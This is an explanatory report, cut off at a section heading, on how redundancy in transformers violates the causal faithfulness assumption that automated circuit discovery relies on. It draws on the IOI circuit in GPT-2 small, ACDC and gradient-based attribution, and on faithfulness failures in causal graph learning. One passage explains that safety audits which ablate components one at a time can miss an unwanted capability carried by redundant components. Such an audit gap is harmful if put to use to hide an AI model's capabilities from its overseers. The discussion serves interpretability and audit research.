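# Does redundancy in neural networks violate the assumptions of automated circuit discovery?

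## Circuits, interventions and the two meanings of faithfulness

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the parts of a trained neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. The usual procedure is to disturb one part of the network and discard that part if the output hardly changes. At first researchers did this by hand, over many rounds. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that several groups had been following and automates one time-consuming step, the search for the connections that matter.

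Causal graph learning, an older field that works out from data which variables influence which, relies on a similar inference that variables with no detectable dependence have no causal link. This inference fails when two influences cancel. It can also fail in a neural network when components or paths are redundant, meaning that each could support the same behaviour, so disturbing one leaves the output unchanged.

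### The residual stream and the computational graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, is small by today's standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes weights that determine how strongly it attends to that position and each earlier one, then uses them to bring in a transformed mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP processes each position separately.

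Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the view of this architecture that circuit research has used since. Each position in the text has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every head and every MLP takes the current vector as its input and adds its own output to it. If one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

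$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the encoded token and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the sum of the outputs of the heads in layer $k$. A last matrix converts the final vector into logits.

The stream is therefore a running sum, and whatever a head in layer 2 adds to it is still there in layer 11 unless a later component subtracts it. In the network's computational graph, the nodes are components and the edges are the connections along which they pass signals. Because every later component receives the sum, the graph needs an edge from each component to all later ones. Researchers can choose whole layers, heads and MLPs, or single neurons as the nodes. At the level Conmy and colleagues chose, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as the part that produces a given behaviour.

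The components' outputs are simply added together, but each component can process the running sum in complex ways. Changing the output of a head in layer 9 changes the input to everything in layers 10 and 11, and those components may respond in ways that are hard to predict from the head alone. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the running sum carries information past every component by construction, so no single head or MLP is ever the only route from input to output.

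### A task to measure: indirect object identification

The standard example in this literature comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The competing name is "John", the subject, which occurs twice. A simple rule solves this task, called indirect object identification (IOI): collect the names, drop the one that repeats, and output the other.

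Wang and colleagues measured performance mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the competing one. Over more than 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so 3.56 means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The probability of "Mary" averaged only 49%, because many other words could follow "gave a drink to".

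Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for trusting the logit difference more than that probability. It ignores components that only raise the logits of names in general, and it is nearly linear in the residual stream, so a head that adds one unit in favour of "Mary" scores one unit whatever the other heads do. But the difference also rises when the wrong name's logit falls, so a disturbance that only damages the model can look like an improvement.

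### Ablation, patching, noising and denoising

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that lacks the information of interest, while the rest of the network runs as usual. Wang and colleagues call this "knocking out" the component. The crudest replacement is zero, which they found gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average level of the output they receive, so zero ablation can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the task.

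They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. These sentences had the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. Conmy and colleagues preferred resample ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on some other input. The argument for it is that zeros and averages can put a network into states that no real text produces.

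Resample ablation is one use of a more general technique, activation patching, which runs the network on one prompt while setting a component to its value on another. One needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. There are two directions:

- Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run. If the logit difference collapses, the component's normal value was necessary to keep the behaviour going.
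- Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run. If the behaviour comes back, that value was sufficient to restore it.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric experiments. For instance, denoising a late head may restore the correct answer even if the earlier heads are not patched, because the value copied in already reflects what those heads did on the clean prompt. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising is the usual default. It is also where redundancy causes the most obvious problems, because when one component's value is corrupted, its duplicate still holds a clean one.

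A null result can also occur because patching only finds components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Suppose the corrupted prompt keeps both names and only changes who does the giving. A head that detects that some name should come next has the same output on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, even though the model needs it for the task. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise trying several corruptions, and changing all the names when the aim is to find every relevant component.

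### The heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Their main tool was path patching, which changes a head's output only in the input to one chosen later component. This let them identify the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They did not study the MLPs. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

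| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record which word came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that record to produce the same signal by another route |
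| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, pick up the signal and steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | Heads 0 and 7 of layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 of layer 10; heads 2 and 9 of layer 11 | Normally do little of the copying, but take it over if the name movers are out of action |

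The name movers are the best understood. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When Wang and colleagues computed what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers give a similar result with the sign reversed. Nobody knows quite why a model contains heads that make the right answer less likely, but Wang and colleagues guess that they limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

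Three things in this table matter for the argument about redundancy. The duplicate token heads and the induction heads deliver the same signal by different routes. The name movers and negative name movers push the same logits in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel. The backup name movers barely show up while the network is intact.

The head labels are only approximate. Of the eight backup heads, only four resemble name movers in what they attend to and copy. Two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in another model, Pythia-160M, that earlier work on IOI had labelled a previous token head. On 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The GPT-2 circuit is still the field's common test case. *ObserverBench*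 (2026) tests predictions about interventions on the circuit, taking its name mover, backup and negative groups as known.

### Two meanings of faithfulness

Causal graph learning and circuit discovery both use the word "faithfulness", for unrelated things.

In causal graph learning, faithfulness is an assumption about the system under study, namely that variables connected in the causal graph are also statistically dependent. This report calls it causal faithfulness. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) show how it can fail, using a gene A that affects gene C both directly and through a gene B. The effect through B cancels the direct effect, so C stays the same whatever happens to A. An interventional version of the assumption, which applies to experiments rather than passive data, requires that intervening on a variable change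 everything causally downstream of it. The gene example also violates this version, because intervening on A leaves C unchanged.

In circuit discovery, faithfulness is a score for how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues write $F(M)$ for the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit alone, and compute $|F(M)-F(C)|$, so a smaller number means a more faithful circuit. Other researchers report the share of performance that the circuit recovers, where larger is better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which an input is copied to two nodes, A and B, and the output is on if either node is on. The circuits made up of A alone, B alone and both nodes therefore all have a perfect score.

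Researchers must assume causal faithfulness before they draw conclusions from missing effects, whereas they measure circuit faithfulness afterwards, on a circuit they have already found. A good circuit faithfulness score does not show that the assumption holds. In the two-node example, the network violates interventional faithfulness because switching off A changes nothing downstream, but the circuit consisting of A alone reproduces the output exactly.

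### If cutting a component changes nothing

Circuit discovery assumes that a component plays no part, or at least usually plays no part, if removing it has no effect. It needs this assumption because it cannot test every combination of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Removing components or connections one at a time is feasible, but it is reliable only if removing any important one by itself has an effect.

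Researchers seldom state this condition. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list it as an unstated assumption of activation patching that a patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. They examined ten interpretability papers, including those of Wang and Conmy and their colleagues, and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the criticism is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who did look for hidden copies of their heads. Because of these copies, they also proposed a further criterion, completeness, which tests whether the circuit responds to the removal of its parts as the full model does. But Lin and Liu are right that a good score on a validation metric does not by itself show that the model uses the proposed mechanism.

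Safety audits often depend on showing that an effect is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that call for mechanistic analysis, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Suppose an auditor looks for the components behind an unwanted behaviour by ablating them one at a time. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, ablating either one leaves it intact, so both will appear harmless. If the auditor then disables the circuit that the search did find, the behaviour may continue through the components that the search ruled out.

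## The faithfulness assumption in causal graph learning and how it fails

Removing an edge from a causal graph carries the same risk as concluding that a redundant component plays no role, because a cause can be present even when no effect is visible. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about how serious that risk is. Much of their theory concerns observational data, collected without intervening on the system, so it starts from statistical dependence and introduces interventions later.

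### From causal graphs to independence

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y if X directly causes Y. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) counts X as a direct cause of Y if intervening to change X changes the probabilities of Y while every other variable is held fixed, for at least one choice of the fixed values. The variables with arrows into Y are its parents, and the variables reachable by following arrows out of Y are its descendants. Most of the theory deals with graphs that have no loops.

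The causal Markov condition links such a graph to data. Under this condition, a variable is independent of every other variable except its descendants, given the values of its parents. Suppose a pill causes chest pain only by causing blood clots. Among women who have clots, those on the pill should then report chest pain no more often than the rest. The graph has to include every common cause of its variables, because an omitted one can make two variables correlate when neither affects the other.

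A rule called d-separation identifies all the independences that follow from the Markov condition. It checks whether each path between two variables can carry a dependence, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. A chain (A → B → C) and a fork (A ← B → C) both carry a dependence unless we condition on B, which means comparing only cases with the same value of B. A collider (A → B ← C) blocks dependence unless we condition on B or one of its descendants. For example, if two coins are tossed independently and a bell rings mostly when they differ, anyone who hears the bell and sees one coin can make a good guess at the other. Two variables are d-separated by a set of other variables if conditioning on that set blocks every path between them.

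Under the Markov condition, d-separation implies independence, but independence does not imply d-separation. For example, a graph with an edge between every pair of variables has no d-separated pairs, so it satisfies the condition for any data, including data with many independences. Causal faithfulness is the additional assumption that the only independences in the data are those that d-separation implies, so every independence found reflects a missing edge or a blocked path.

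### How the PC algorithm removes edges

The PC algorithm, which Spirtes and colleagues published in 1991, is probably the best-known method for learning a graph from independence tests. It works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test each connected pair for independence, at first without conditioning on anything, then conditioning on one neighbouring variable, then on two, and so on. At the first independence, delete the edge and record the conditioning set.
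3. Find the triples in which X and Z are both connected to Y but not to each other. If Y is missing from the set on record for X and Z, treat Y as a collider and draw X → Y ← Z.
4. Direct any remaining edge for which the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider.

Step 2 relies on the theorem that two variables in a graph share an edge if and only if no conditioning set d-separates them. The algorithm can't see the graph, so it infers d-separation from independence in the data, and only faithfulness justifies that inference. If faithfulness fails, the independence may result from particular parameter values rather than the graph's structure, and PC may delete a real edge. PC never restores a deleted edge, and the separating set it recorded for that edge then leads to errors in step 3.

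### A cancellation in numbers

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, work through the smallest linear system in which this can happen:

$$X_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad X_2=aX_1+\varepsilon_2,\qquad X_3=bX_1+cX_2+\varepsilon_3.$$

The three noise terms are independent of one another, with mean zero and variance one. $X_1$ affects $X_3$ along two paths, directly with strength $b$ and through $X_2$ with strength $ac$, so

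$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_3)=b+ac.$$

Take $a=2$, $c=0.5$ and $b=-1$. The indirect effect is $+1$, the direct effect is $-1$, and the covariance is zero. Substituting the second equation into the third gives $X_3=0.5\,\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3$, from which $X_1$ has vanished. The correlations are:

| Pair | Correlation | Correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.89 | 0.91 |
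| $X_2$ and $X_3$ | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| $X_1$ and $X_3$ | 0 | −0.41 |

In its first round, PC tests each pair without conditioning. It finds $X_1$ and $X_3$ independent, deletes the edge between them and records the empty set as their separating set. No test removes the other two edges, which leaves $X_1 - X_2 - X_3$. Since $X_2$ is not in the separating set, step 3 makes it a collider, and PC returns $X_1 \to X_2 \leftarrow X_3$.

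This graph lacks the direct edge from $X_1$ to $X_3$ and reverses the arrow between $X_2$ and $X_3$. It implies that intervening on $X_2$ would not change $X_3$, but raising $X_2$ by one unit raises $X_3$ by half a unit.

More data would not help. Let $X_1$ have variance 1, let $X_3$ be an independent variable with variance 1.25, and set $X_2=2X_1+0.4X_3$ plus noise of variance 0.8. This model has the wrong graph and exactly the same variances and covariances as the true one. If all the noise is normally distributed, the two models generate identical data. (Linear models with non-normal noise are more fortunate, because methods that use more than independence tests can recover their graph.)

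Knowing the order of the variables would help. Uhler and colleagues point out that if $X_1$ is known to come before $X_2$, and $X_2$ before $X_3$, only the test that conditions on $X_2$ matters for the direct edge between $X_1$ and $X_3$. That correlation is −0.41, so the edge stays. PC wrongly deletes the edge because it is not given the order, so it has to delete an edge if its two variables are independent under any conditioning set.

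### Pills, coins, copies and a dog

The classic real-world example comes from Hesslow (1976). Contraceptive pills put a chemical in the blood that promotes thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which promotes thrombosis too. If the two effects happen to be equally strong, women who take the pill get thrombosis as often as women who do not, even though the pill causes some clots and prevents others. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, write this case as a linear system of the same form as the one above.

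Faithfulness can also fail without any cancelling paths. Zhang and Spirtes adapt an example from Judea Pearl in which two people each flip a fair coin. A bell rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they differ. Given the result of either coin alone, the bell rings half the time. All three pairs of variables are therefore independent, so PC deletes every edge in the first round and returns three unconnected nodes. But the two coins jointly affect the bell. Two heads and a ringing bell occur with probability 0.05, whereas independence would give 0.125. This is a noisy version of the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is true when its two inputs differ. Marx and colleagues show that even if someone notices the three-way dependence, independence tests on these three variables cannot identify which one is the common effect, because the pattern is the same for all three.

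Deterministic relations cause a different kind of failure. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, and C is an exact copy of B, so the true graph is A → B → C. All three variables are perfectly correlated, but conditioning on any one of them makes the other two constant and therefore independent of each other. When PC starts conditioning on single variables, it deletes two of the three edges and keeps the last only because that pair has no other neighbour left to condition on. It always ends with one edge instead of two, and the order of the tests determines which one.

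An exact copy is easy to spot in data, so Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, considers deterministic failures the least worrying. Near-copies are harder to spot. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis et al., 2026) describes a hidden variable that affects both a treatment and an outcome and almost determines the treatment. Conditioning on the treatment then nearly fixes the hidden variable too, and the resulting independences suggest there is no hidden common cause when there is a strong one.

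The last case is the closest to a backup component. A right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, but pressing with either hand causes the explosion, so the bite makes no difference to whether the building explodes. Zhang and Spirtes, who take the story from the philosopher Michael McDermott, stress that no two paths cancel here, since there is only one, from bite to hand to explosion. PC correctly leaves out an edge between bite and explosion, but it then makes the hand a collider, which implies that the explosion influences which hand he uses.

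### Are violations rare?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. In the linear example, the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that cancel form the surface $b=-ac$ in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so if the three numbers are drawn from any smooth distribution, the probability of landing on it is zero. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved a result of this kind for linear systems in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Meek (1995) proved in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* that, when variables have finitely many values, almost all distributions are faithful for any given graph.

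*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any particular family of distributions. Every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, so unfaithful distributions never fill a whole region. A faithful distribution also stays faithful under any small enough change.

These theorems concern exact zeros, but a finite sample can't distinguish a correlation of zero from a sufficiently small one. Zhang and Spirtes therefore proposed a stronger assumption, strong faithfulness, which requires that whenever a conditioning set does not d-separate two variables, their correlation given that set exceeds some threshold $\lambda$ in absolute value. For PC to be reliable with a fixed number of variables, $\lambda$ has to be on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. That is roughly 0.01 for ten thousand samples and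 0.001 for a million.

Near-violations do have volume, and Uhler and colleagues measured how much. The surface $b=-ac$ becomes a slab with some thickness, and it is only one of several. Three fully connected variables already have six surfaces on which some correlation vanishes. In larger graphs the surfaces multiply and bend more sharply, so that their thickened versions take up more of the space. Simulations with random graphs of ten variables, each connected to two others on average, and with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, gave these shares of systems that violate strong faithfulness:

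| Threshold $\lambda$ | Share in violation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 70% |

The shape of the graph matters a great deal. For three kinds of graph they proved that the share in violation is at least $1-(1-\lambda)^m$, where $m$ depends on the shape. With ten variables and $\lambda=0.01$:

- A tree, with only one path between any two variables, has $m=9$, which gives at least 9%.
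- A single ring of variables has $m=46$, which gives at least 37%.
- A graph in which one variable acts on another through eight parallel intermediates has $m=1032$, which gives more than 99.9%.

To test whether these figures mostly count connections too weak to matter, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. The problem shrank a lot for trees but hardly at all for the graph with parallel routes, where strong effects have many ways to cancel. Of their results, this one poses the most serious problem for anyone who studies redundant systems.

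A system counts as a violation if even one of its many correlations is too small, so a violation rate of 90% does not mean that PC gets 90% of its edges wrong. The percentages also depend on the uniform distribution of the coefficients and on noise terms of equal variance. Whatever the exact percentages, for any sample size some faithful systems are close enough to a violation to mislead PC, so no single sample size is large enough for all of them.

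Soares and colleagues still treat this as an open problem in 2026. They propose replacing faithfulness with "naturalness", the principle that a weak association should not conceal a strong causal effect. The thresholds for "weak" and "strong" would come from experiments on similar problems. This seems more honest than making an all-or-nothing assumption, but it requires comparable systems in which researchers have already measured the true effects.

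### Systems that balance themselves

The measure-zero defence also assumes that the coefficients in natural systems are drawn from something like a smooth distribution. Andersen (2012), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares this with reasoning about rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people meet them all the time because they don't get their numbers by drawing at random. Similarly, biologists study organisms that have survived, often because some internal quantity stays constant when the surroundings change, so the systems they study are not drawn at random either.

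Andersen's example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides. Several mechanisms, including two ion pumps in the muscle cells and the ability to seal off the mantle, keep the animal's internal salinity steady. External salinity affects internal salinity by more than one route, but the two are independent over the range the slugs normally encounter. Ancestors whose mechanisms were badly matched tended to die, so selection favoured mechanisms that balanced each other. Mazaheri and colleagues make the same argument about engineered systems and gene networks, in which control mechanisms produce cancellation by design.

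The balance doesn't have to be exact either. If a process recovers from a disturbance within 50 milliseconds and an instrument takes a reading every 500 milliseconds, the data will show no effect. Andersen concedes that the right experiment would expose such a case. But choosing that experiment requires knowing the causal graph, which the investigator is trying to find.

Weinberger agrees that self-regulating systems violate faithfulness, and thinks they do so all the time, but he denies that cancelling paths are the reason. His example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. A brief change in the engine's load at step 0 has a causal path to its speed at step 100, but by then the feedback has removed its effect. This happens without any two coefficients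 having to match, so the measure-zero argument does not apply.

He then argues that the violation does little harm. The load and the speed are visibly dependent on a short time scale. On a long one, a brief change in load makes no difference to the speed, so a graph for that scale correctly omits the edge from load to speed. The violation appears only in a graph that follows the short-term steps all the way to equilibrium.

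Weinberger had also replied earlier to cases where someone deliberately balances the effects, such as a city that improves its roads and hires just enough police to offset the extra speeding. The decision to hire is itself a cause, so a complete graph has to include it. Assumptions other than faithfulness can then rule out some of the supposed counterexamples.

Weinberger's argument about time scales is convincing as an account of how the regulated system behaves. It is much less useful for predicting what will happen when the regulator breaks, because that depends on the short-term connections, which data from the working system at equilibrium do not reveal.

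*When Dependence Disappears* describes another way dependence can fade without precise tuning. In a toy ecosystem, predators hold back the growth of their prey in one phase, and the relation has the opposite sign in the other. The relation almost disappears in data that pool both phases equally. The paper presents this as a structural feature of many nonlinear systems. That is plausible, but the two phases still need roughly equal weight, which is a looser form of balance than $b=-ac$.

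### Which violations show up in the data

Zhang and Spirtes call a violation of faithfulness detectable if the pattern of independences does not fit any graph faithfully, and undetectable if it faithfully fits a wrong graph. The linear example is undetectable, since the data fit $X_1 \to X_2 \leftarrow X_3$ perfectly. The example of the coins and the bell is detectable because three variables that are independent in pairs but dependent as a trio do not fit any graph faithfully. The dog bite example is also detectable, because bite and explosion are independent whether or not one conditions on the hand. Under faithfulness, a chain would make them independent only when one conditions on the hand, and a collider only when one does not.

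Zhang and Spirtes distinguished two parts of faithfulness. Adjacency-faithfulness requires that variables joined by an edge stay dependent under every conditioning set, and PC relies on this to delete edges correctly. Orientation-faithfulness concerns triples such as bite, hand and explosion, and PC relies on it to direct the arrows. They proved that if adjacency-faithfulness holds, any failure of orientation-faithfulness is detectable. Their Conservative PC algorithm uses this result by checking all the relevant conditioning sets instead of stopping at the first one that makes two variables independent. If the results conflict about whether a variable is a collider, it marks the triple as ambiguous.

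Whether the cancellation in the pill case is detectable depends on which variables one measures. With only pill, pregnancy and thrombosis, it is undetectable. It becomes detectable if one adds a fourth variable, either the clotting chemical, so that the pill no longer has a direct edge to thrombosis, or blood flow as a step between pregnancy and thrombosis. Either addition breaks up a triangle, a set of three variables with an edge between every two. Zhang and Spirtes proved that, under weak background assumptions, every undetectable violation of faithfulness involves a triangle in which effects cancel.

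The theorem suggests that sparse graphs are fairly safe from undetectable violations of faithfulness, since they contain few triangles. Dense graphs are more vulnerable, including the computational graph of a transformer, where any three components in different layers form a triangle. The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of which variables are independent, so in a finite sample even a detectable violation may go unnoticed.

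### Intervening does not remove the problem

Causal graph learning still needs a faithfulness assumption when an experimenter can change variables and observe the effects. If changing $X_2$ changes $X_3$, the arrow cannot point from $X_3$ to $X_2$. But if $X_3$ stays the same, that is evidence that $X_2$ does not cause $X_3$ only if interventional faithfulness holds. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) traces this assumption to a 2001 paper by Tian and Pearl, who called it "influentiality".

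Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024), in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, give it its present name and add a threshold. Write $P(X_j)$ for the distribution of $X_j$ in the undisturbed system, $P(X_j \mid do(X_i))$ for its distribution after an intervention on $X_i$, and $D$ for some measure of the distance between the two. A system with its set of interventions is interventionally faithful at threshold $\varepsilon$ if, for every variable $X_i$ that somebody intervenes on and every other variable $X_j$,

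$$D\big(P(X_j),\,P(X_j\mid do(X_i))\big)>\varepsilon \iff \text{the graph has a directed path from } X_i \text{ to } X_j.$$

The linear example breaks this as well. Set $X_1$ to any value $x$. Then $X_2=2x+\varepsilon_2$, and

$$X_3=-x+0.5\,(2x+\varepsilon_2)+\varepsilon_3=0.5\,\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3.$$

The value $x$ drops out, and $X_3$ keeps its mean of zero and variance of 1.25 however large $x$ is, even though $X_1$ has two directed paths to it. Intervening on $X_2$ does shift $X_3$, so an experimenter would correct the arrow that PC reversed but would still miss the edge from $X_1$ to $X_3$.

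Chevalley and colleagues also defend their assumption with the measure-zero argument, showing that in a linear system with coefficients drawn independently from a continuous distribution, interventional faithfulness holds with probability one at $\varepsilon=0$. The earlier objection still applies, because a finite experiment needs a threshold above zero. They also analyse a weaker condition, under which an intervention need only detectably change the variable's direct effects, not everything further downstream. They intend this to cover cancelling paths, but the condition still fails in the example, because $X_3$ is a direct effect of $X_1$ and does not respond.

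Interventions solve the problem of copies, but not the problems in the coin and dog-bite examples. If B copies A and C copies B, forcing B to a new value changes C but not A, which shows the order of copying. But forcing one coin to heads still leaves the bell ringing half the time, and making the dog bite the terrorist's right hand does not save the building.

Adding a second intervention to the first exposes these hidden links. Forcing one coin to heads makes the bell respond to the other, and a dog bite prevents the explosion if somebody has tied the man's left hand. In the linear example, holding $X_2$ fixed blocks the indirect path, so each unit added to $X_1$ lowers $X_3$ by one. Mazaheri and colleagues base a method for learning graphs on joint interventions of this last kind.

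## How circuit discovery methods decide what to remove, and what they assume

Unlike someone studying genes or blood clots, someone searching for a circuit already has the causal graph. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a neural network as a complete causal graph, whose components and connections fully determine how an input becomes an output. Researchers can read every value inside the network and set any component to any value. However, they do not know which connections matter for a particular task, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

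The main methods remove an edge by noising it: the model runs on the clean prompt, but along each removed edge the receiving component gets the sender's value from a corrupted prompt. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ in the clean run (which may already reflect removals upstream) and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. Component $v$ then receives

$$\sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,z_u+(1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\big),$$

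where the switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge still in place and 0 for a removed one. With every switch at 1, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With every switch at 0, it behaves as if it had received the corrupted prompt. The methods differ in how they set the switches.

### ACDC: one edge at a time, starting from the output

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the complete graph and works backwards:

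1. Take the components in order from last to first, beginning with the output.
2. For each edge that enters the current component, remove it temporarily and leave all earlier deletions in place.
3. Measure how far the output now is from the full model's output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
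4. If the removal raised the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.

With $G$ for the full model and $H$ for the graph as it stands at that moment, ACDC deletes edge $e$ if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which an earlier manual study had found.

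Each test removes an edge from a graph that is already partly pruned, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. By default, ACDC tests edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. On one task, in which a small model repeats sequences from earlier in the text, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order of the heads, which implies that the importance of at least some edges depends on which others have already been removed.

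The threshold also strongly affects the size of the circuit. In a small model that completes Python documentation, which has 1,377 edges, a threshold of 0.005 left a circuit of 258 edges and a threshold of 0.095 left 34. One head, described in the earlier manual analysis as supporting but non-essential, appeared only in the larger circuits. If a model gives two tokens equal probability, ACDC with a threshold of 0.095 would still delete an edge whose removal made one token 2.4 times as likely as the other. At 0.005, the limit is about 1.2 times.

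ACDC counts only increases in the divergence, so it deletes any edge whose removal brings the output closer to the full model's. With the logit difference as the metric, ACDC did not recover the negative name movers of the IOI circuit, because removing them raises the logit difference, which is treated as an improvement. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

### EAP and EAP-IG: scoring every edge with gradients

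ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write that this number grows exponentially with the number of components. That overstates the cost, since the algorithm tests each edge once and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. It is still slow, and their alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effects instead of measuring them:

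$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L .$$

Here $L$ is the metric on the clean prompt, and the gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which $L$ changes with each number in the input to $v$. The first factor is the change that removing the edge would make to that input. Multiplying this factor by the gradient gives the amount $L$ would change if it changed linearly with that input.

A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives the gradients for all components at once. EAP can therefore score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. It averages each edge's scores over many pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top $k$. EAP scores every edge in the intact model, so the scores don't account for the removal of other edges. The straight-line estimate can also differ a good deal from the effect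 of patching the edge.

The estimate fails completely when the metric's gradient is zero at the clean prompt, because a larger change to the input can still alter the output. This always happens with KL divergence, because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, and the gradient at the minimum is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use other metrics, such as the logit difference.

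Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with flat spots by taking the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the encoded tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts. Their method, EAP-IG (the letters stand for "integrated gradients", an older technique for finding which input words matter), computes

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(s'+\tfrac{k}{m}(s-s')\right).$$

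The model runs on $m$ blends of the two prompts, from mostly corrupted to fully clean, and the score uses the average gradient. They found $m=5$ was enough. In principle this takes $m$ times as long as EAP, but it works with KL divergence because the model's output on a blended prompt differs from its output on the clean one. They also replaced the simple ranking with a greedy search over the scored edges, which gave more faithful circuits.

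### Edge pruning: learning all the masks together

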